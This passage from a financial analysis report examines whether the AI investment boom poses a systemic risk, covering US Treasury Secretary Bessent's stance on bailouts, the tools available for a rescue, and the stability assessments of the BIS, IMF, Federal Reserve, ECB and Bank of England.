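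In a CNBC interview in September 2026, Bessent refused to give AI companies a "liability shield". The remarks that Pringle quotes concern legal responsibility for harm that AI might cause, and came after an Anthropic researcher had warned that AI might wipe out humanity. They do not mention the companies' debts. A social media post misreported them as a refusal to cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's private borrowing, and *The credit cracks are spreading from empty offices to the AI boom* (Mark, 2026) repeated the error. The interview is therefore not evidence, as is often claimed, that Bessent has ruled out a financial rescue.

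### Would the government keep the promise?

A promise not to rescue a company is easy to believe if the company's failure would do little harm to anyone else. If a rescue would cost $50 billion, the government can refuse when the failure would cause $10 billion of damage elsewhere, but almost any government would pay to prevent $500 billion of damage, whatever it had said beforehand. Lenders can work this out too, and if they expect a rescue, they lend more at lower rates, which makes the eventual failure more damaging.

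The government's refusal to help therefore depends on Bessent being right that AI is not a systemic problem. In September 2008 the authorities let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, partly to show that they would not save everyone. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, from the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against corporate power, describes how the fear of wrecking the economy led to one rescue after another that year.

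Sacks's argument that others would replace a failed company assumes that customers still want AI. It also addresses only who would supply AI, while the danger to the financial system comes from the debts the failed company couldn't repay. Other banks could have done Lehman's work, but the money market fund that had lent to Lehman still lost money.

The government might also want to rescue an AI company that posed no risk to the financial system. Bessent has said it is "game over" if the United States loses to China in AI. A Treasury Secretary who believes that would find it hard to let a leading American AI lab close, even if its lenders could bear the loss.

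In the autumn of 2026, investors did not seem to expect government help for the weaker companies. If they had thought the government would repay CoreWeave's bonds, they would not have demanded a yield of 15%.

### The tools for a rescue

The government could save the lenders without saving the AI companies. In 2008 it let many housebuilders go bankrupt while supporting the banks that had financed housing. The administration could likewise let a neocloud fail, lend to its lenders, and still claim to have kept Sacks's promise.

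The Federal Reserve would probably act first. It can cut interest rates, buy government bonds and lend to banks against good collateral. In an emergency it can also lend outside the banking system, if Bessent approves the programme. Since 2010 the law has required such programmes to be open to many borrowers, so the Fed could not lend to a single company as it did to AIG.

In March 2020 the Fed announced a programme of this kind to buy corporate bonds, with Treasury money to absorb the first losses. Investors started buying bonds again before the Fed had bought any. The Fed later accepted bonds from some companies, such as Ford, that had just lost their investment-grade ratings. A similar programme could help Oracle if its rating fell to junk. Buying CoreWeave's unsecured bonds would be harder to justify, because they are already rated junk.

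The Treasury has less money of its own to use, so Congress would have to approve a large rescue, as it did in 2008 and 2020. The department controls the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which exists mainly to influence the dollar's exchange rate. It used the fund to guarantee money market funds in 2008, and Bessent used it in October 2025 for a $20 billion currency deal with Argentina. The Argentina deal was small compared with the $750 billion that companies were spending on AI in a year.

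If a large private credit firm were failing, Bessent could instead hand it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency that closes failed banks. He would need a recommendation from the agency and the Fed, and would have to consult the president. The agency would then wind the firm down and make its shareholders and creditors take the losses. It could borrow from the Treasury to avoid selling the firm's assets in a rush. Congress created this power in 2010, and no Treasury secretary has used it.

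The government could also buy shares in an AI company. It took a stake in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and Bessent said afterwards that deals in other industries might follow, though he ruled out Nvidia, according to Fox Business' *Bessent says Trump exploring stakes in 'other industries' after Intel deal*. NOTUS reports that Trump has suggested taking stakes in AI companies so that the public can share in their growth. Buying such a stake during a slump would give the company the same cash as a bailout.

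The federal government already provides some help. *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists tax credits for data centres and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply power for Microsoft. These subsidies are not rescues, but they make it harder to say where ordinary support ends.

Taxpayers could also pay without any decision in Washington. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, points out that private equity firms own life insurers that hold AI-related private loans. When a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders up to a limit, commonly $250,000 for an annuity. Other insurers cover the cost through a levy, and many states let them deduct it from their taxes over several years. If insurers paid $10 billion and deducted all of it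 over five years, states would lose $2 billion in revenue a year.

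## What do central banks and international bodies say?

Between June and November 2026, five of the main official watchdogs treated AI as a risk to financial stability, but none predicted a financial crisis. Most of their warnings were that share prices could fall sharply if AI profits disappoint, and that debt could spread the losses.

The earliest of the five assessments came from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. *Progress and peril* (BIS, 2026), the first chapter of its annual report, is dated 28 June. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published its Global Financial Stability Report on 13 October, summarised in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026). The Federal Reserve followed on 13 November, the European Central Bank (ECB) on 18 November and the Bank of England on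 26 November.

| Body | High prices | Sharp fall | Recession | Systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Yes | Possible | A risk, judging by four earlier booms | Possible, through credit markets |
| IMF | Expectations are optimistic | One of three main risks | No forecast | Banks resilient overall, with more weak ones than a year ago |
| Federal Reserve | Near the top of their historical range | Possible if profits disappoint | Weaker growth possible | Large companies might absorb the losses |
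| ECB | Dependent on very ambitious profit forecasts | Possible, and perhaps abrupt | No forecast | "Potential systemic risks", though banks have little direct exposure |
| Bank of England | Still high after the autumn's falls | Repeated swings already | No forecast | More chance of several shocks at once, but UK system resilient so far |

### Canals, railways and electricity

The BIS compares AI with four earlier investment booms: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s, and the dotcom boom. Each began with a real technical breakthrough, which attracted more money than the new businesses could repay. Investment then fell, and a recession followed. The BIS economists write that the AI boom's scale and pace "bear resemblance to these precedents", and they treat this as a near-term risk. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The central bank of central banks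 just released its flagship annual report* that they do not go as far as calling AI a bubble.

Those recessions ranged from mild to catastrophic, and much of the difference came from how people had paid for the construction. American states borrowed heavily in the 1830s to build canals and set up banks, and by 1843 eight of them had defaulted. Many buyers of British railway shares paid a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments. The companies demanded those instalments in 1846 and 1847, just as a poor harvest and rising interest rates were making money scarce.

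In the 1920s, American electricity companies often belonged to chains of holding companies, each with its own debts, and some of the chains collapsed in the Great Depression. But thousands of bank failures did far more to cause the Depression than unneeded power stations. After 2000, banks kept lending, and the recession was short.

The comparison therefore supports a warning of recession better than one of systemic crisis. Even for recession it is incomplete, because all four slumps had other causes too and the BIS chose booms that ended badly. The US economy kept growing, for example, when oil prices collapsed after 2014 and US energy companies cut drilling spending by more than half.

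The technology companies' leases and take-or-pay contracts are a modern counterpart to the railway instalments, because both are promises made during a boom that have to be kept after it. But railway building peaked at around 7% of British output, while AI investment in 2026 was about 2% of US GDP.

### Why well-run companies might spend too much

The BIS also offers an explanation that doesn't assume companies are acting foolishly. The five largest hyperscalers planned to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined, partly because they expect only a few companies to win most of the market. BIS economists modelled this as a contest in which rivals push each other to spend more, which reduces the industry's total gain and, in bad scenarios, turns it into a loss.

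A textbook contest with invented numbers shows how this works. Five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each can expect a share of the market equal to its share of their total spending. Each company does best by spending $160 billion if the others do the same. Together they spend $800 billion and make a profit of $200 billion. With only two companies, total spending would be $500 billion. If the five spend their money and the market turns out to be worth only $700 billion, they lose a combined $100 billion.

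This weakens Bessent's argument that the people running the AI companies are the cleverest in the world and believe in the technology. In the example, all five companies chose sensibly and the technology worked, but they still lost money.

Shortages can make the overspending worse. The BIS notes that electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment are scarce, so companies sign long contracts to secure future supplies. If demand is then lower than expected, they still have to pay.

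### How worried are officials about share prices?

The Federal Reserve found that most asset prices were near the top of their historical range. According to 樊, it also reported that shares had become cheaper relative to expected profits over the past year, because forecasts of those profits had risen. Investors were still accepting unusually little extra return for owning shares instead of safe bonds.

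The ECB focuses on earnings forecasts. Its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, writes in the foreword to its review that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) mentions competition from cheaper AI models and trouble raising money as possible threats to those expectations. The ECB was also concerned about "extreme market concentration" in US technology companies, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). When a few companies make up so much of the market, bad news about one affects almost everyone who owns an index fund.

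The Bank of England judged that AI shares still looked expensive even after their sharp autumn falls, according to CFi's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), a brief report from a Chinese financial site. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had put it more gently on 1 October, saying "Not everybody always wins" (Dina, *‘Not everybody always wins’*, 2026).

AI was the most common answer when the Fed surveyed people about risks to the financial system for its report. In September and October, 87% named it as a prominent risk, up from 50% in the May edition, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *聯儲局調查* (2026).

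The AI category also included cyberattacks that use AI, which Bessent himself has warned about, so the survey does not show that 87% feared a bubble. A general fall in the prices of risky assets was a separate answer, cited by 52%. Respondents thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could do the most severe damage, so the most common worry was not necessarily the most serious.

### The debts behind circular deals

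IMF staff examined 14 deals made since 2023 that involved circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers. AI companies had received about $300 billion in equity investment and $650 billion in debt, and had promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. Even if they used all $950 billion to keep those promises, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors.

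If a company in one of these circular AI deals ran into trouble, its suppliers would lose sales, their stakes in it would lose value, and the debt behind the deal would be at risk. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that Jason Wu of the IMF called this danger a "triple whammy".

The Federal Reserve says the same arrangements could limit the harm a downturn does to the rest of the financial system, because the large companies that guarantee smaller companies' debts might absorb the losses. This finding supports Bessent more than any other in the five assessments.

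But the Fed also warned that these companies could lose much more than their balance sheets show. Seven large technology companies had a little over $800 billion of debt on their books in mid-2026, according to EconoTimes, and have promised $3 trillion in leases and other commitments.

Lenders might not know exactly what secures their loans. The BIS warns that borrowers could pledge the same asset more than once. If a company uses $1 billion of chips as security for two loans of $800 million, each lender believes its loan is safe. If the company fails, the lenders have $1.6 billion of claims on chips worth $1 billion at most.

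The Bank of England and the Fed measure AI borrowing differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI bonds in 2026, or about 8% of all investment-grade company bonds. The Fed put AI's share at about 31%, but it counted more kinds of AI borrower and left banks' own bonds out of the total. The Bank's figures imply a market of about $3.8 trillion, while the Fed's imply one of at most $2.2 trillion. The Bank's lower percentage therefore does not show that it found less borrowing.

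### How a fall in shares could reach other borrowers

Lenders can become nervous when a company's share price falls, even if the company has missed no payments. Suppose investors value a company's assets at $100 billion and it owes $60 billion. If the assets lose 30% of their value, the cushion protecting its lenders shrinks from $40 billion to $10 billion. The Bank for International Settlements thinks that lenders who see this happen at AI companies might also charge other businesses more to borrow. It adds that shares and company bonds rarely fall very sharply at the same time, though they did in 2008 and March 2020.

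Construction and engineering contractors are among the weaker borrowers. They have much smaller cash reserves than the hyperscalers that hire them, so a cancelled data centre could leave a contractor unable to repay its loans while the hyperscaler remained very profitable.

The BIS is also concerned about private credit funds that lend directly to companies. In five years these funds quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies, to about 15% of their portfolios. If those loans lost a third of their value, the funds would lose 5% of their assets. A fund that had borrowed half its money would lose 10% of its own capital, a painful loss but one it could survive.

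Such a fund could run short of cash before it ran out of capital. The IMF says direct-lending funds have promised some companies loans on demand. In a slump, those companies might all ask for their loans just as the fund's investors wanted their money back. The fund would then have less to lend to others, including small businesses with no connection to AI.

Zhang Tao, the BIS's representative for Asia and the Pacific, has said that a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes". His reason was that so much of the money comes from hedge funds and private credit, which regulators supervise less closely than banks. Hedge funds can be forced to sell within days, but many private credit funds limit withdrawals, so their losses would probably emerge more slowly.

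Hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing helped push up French government bond yields in the autumn, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Officials worry about hedge funds spreading trouble in this way, but the effect on other markets was limited, and British government bonds continued to trade normally.

### Could the banks cope?

The IMF tests how banks around the world would fare in a severe downturn. In its latest adverse scenario, banks holding 22% of global banking assets ended with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. A bank can fall short without failing. If it needs $7 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets and has only $6, it is still solvent, but it would probably lend less while it rebuilt its capital.

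The 22% is useful mainly as a measure of banks' capacity to absorb any large shock, which has shrunk slightly. It is not an estimate of what an AI crash would do, because Vamvakidis and Wu don't say how far AI shares fall in the scenario.

The Bank of England concluded from its 2025 stress test that Britain's banks could keep lending even if conditions were much worse than expected, according to Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears*. The scenario included a 5% fall in output, unemployment of 8.5% and a 28% fall in house prices. This test didn't isolate the effects of an AI crash either.

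The ECB came closer to doing so in May, when it modeled the effect of disappointing AI revenue and found that banks would lose at most 1.3% of their equity. In November it again said that banks had no material direct exposure to AI assets, but that losses could reach them through their strong links with funds and insurers. European investors' exposure was growing because American technology companies had started to sell more bonds in euros.

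Of the five bodies, the Bank of England can most directly prepare its banks for such losses. It sets a buffer of extra capital that banks build up in good times to use in a slump. Under the current 2% rate, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted British loans must hold an extra £2 billion. If officials release the buffer, the bank can lose that £2 billion without having to cut its lending to meet the rules.

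The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in the autumn that linked shocks had become more likely, but it kept the buffer rate at 2%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). The IMF wants regulators to go further and set capital requirements and concentration limits for banks' lending to AI and private credit.

### Officials who are closer to Bessent

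Some officials have made arguments very similar to Bessent's. In October 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that AI differed from the dotcom boom because the leading companies had real earnings. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, argued the same month that AI did not threaten financial stability, and that the investment would leave something productive behind even if investors were disappointed.

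Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, gave a more detailed defence in November 2025. He also pointed to the companies' earnings, and added that they had so far borrowed fairly little, though he warned that their building plans might change that. A year later they had borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars more, which makes his argument about debt much weaker. His argument about earnings still holds for the largest companies.

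The research closest to Bessent's view is *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a short BIS paper published in January. The economists judged that the risks to the economy and financial stability "appear moderate". They expected companies to rely more on debt, with private credit playing a rapidly growing part. They also noted that share prices had risen far more than prices in debt markets seemed to justify, so the boom would last only if AI companies met very high profit expectations.

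"Moderate" differs only slightly from Bessent's "I don't see a systemic problem". The BIS sounded more worried in its annual report five months later, but different economists may have written that report, and war in the Middle East had raised inflation and interest rates in the meantime.

In remarks published on 9 November, Bailey said that AI investment was helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected. He also said it could threaten financial stability if markets had overestimated the returns, if profits arrived late, or if the public lost trust in AI (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)).

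### Why officials might warn too much, or too little

A finance minister who voices doubt can start a sell-off, while supervisors are blamed after a crisis if they didn't warn of it. In April 2006 the IMF wrote that banks had made the financial system more resilient by passing credit risk on to a wider range of investors. After the crash, the IMF's evaluation office criticised it for failing to give clear warnings. People now defend private credit with much the same argument about spreading risk, and the IMF is understandably slower to accept it.

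A warning from a body that warns often should change an investor's mind only a little. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 10%, and a central bank would issue a warning 90% of the time if a crisis were coming and 60% of the time if not. A warning should then raise an investor's estimate to only about 14%. Investors should therefore discount supervisors' warnings, as they should Bessent's reassurance.

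In its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025), the IMF said that markets appeared complacent and that prices of risky assets were well above what its models could justify. US shares reached a record high a year later. The IMF may still have been right about their value, but an investor who sold in response would have missed a large rise.

Central banks also have a reason to reassure people about the banks they supervise, since doubts about a bank can start a run. A central bank risks little by criticising an American technology company or a hedge fund, but when it says its own banks are sound, it is in much the same position as Bessent. The IMF doesn't supervise banks, so its finding that they are resilient overall is somewhat more credible.

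The BIS and the ECB both call for stronger rules for funds and other lenders outside banking. The BIS makes a good case that regulators need better data on private credit, because they "cannot respond to risks they cannot see". But an organisation that wants more authority over these lenders may also have an interest in stressing the danger they pose.

The Federal Reserve faces pressure from the White House too. Cailian Press noticed that the Fed's November report attributed high share prices partly to enthusiasm for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The wording may have been a courtesy to him. The same report described how disappointing AI profits could lead to tighter credit and weaker growth, so the wording doesn't show that the Fed softened its findings.

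A change in a body's judgement is more informative than another warning. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* said that losses on AI lending could add to financial risks if share prices fell. By November 2026, the Bank thought AI financing was already making it more likely that trouble in one market would spread to another. The IMF and BIS also became more concerned over the year. These bodies study much of the same data and read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.

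Central banks' actions are also evidence of how worried they are. In the same month that it warned about AI debt, the Bank of England planned to lower capital requirements for some domestic banks, according to CFi. Officials would be unlikely to do that if they expected a banking crisis soon.
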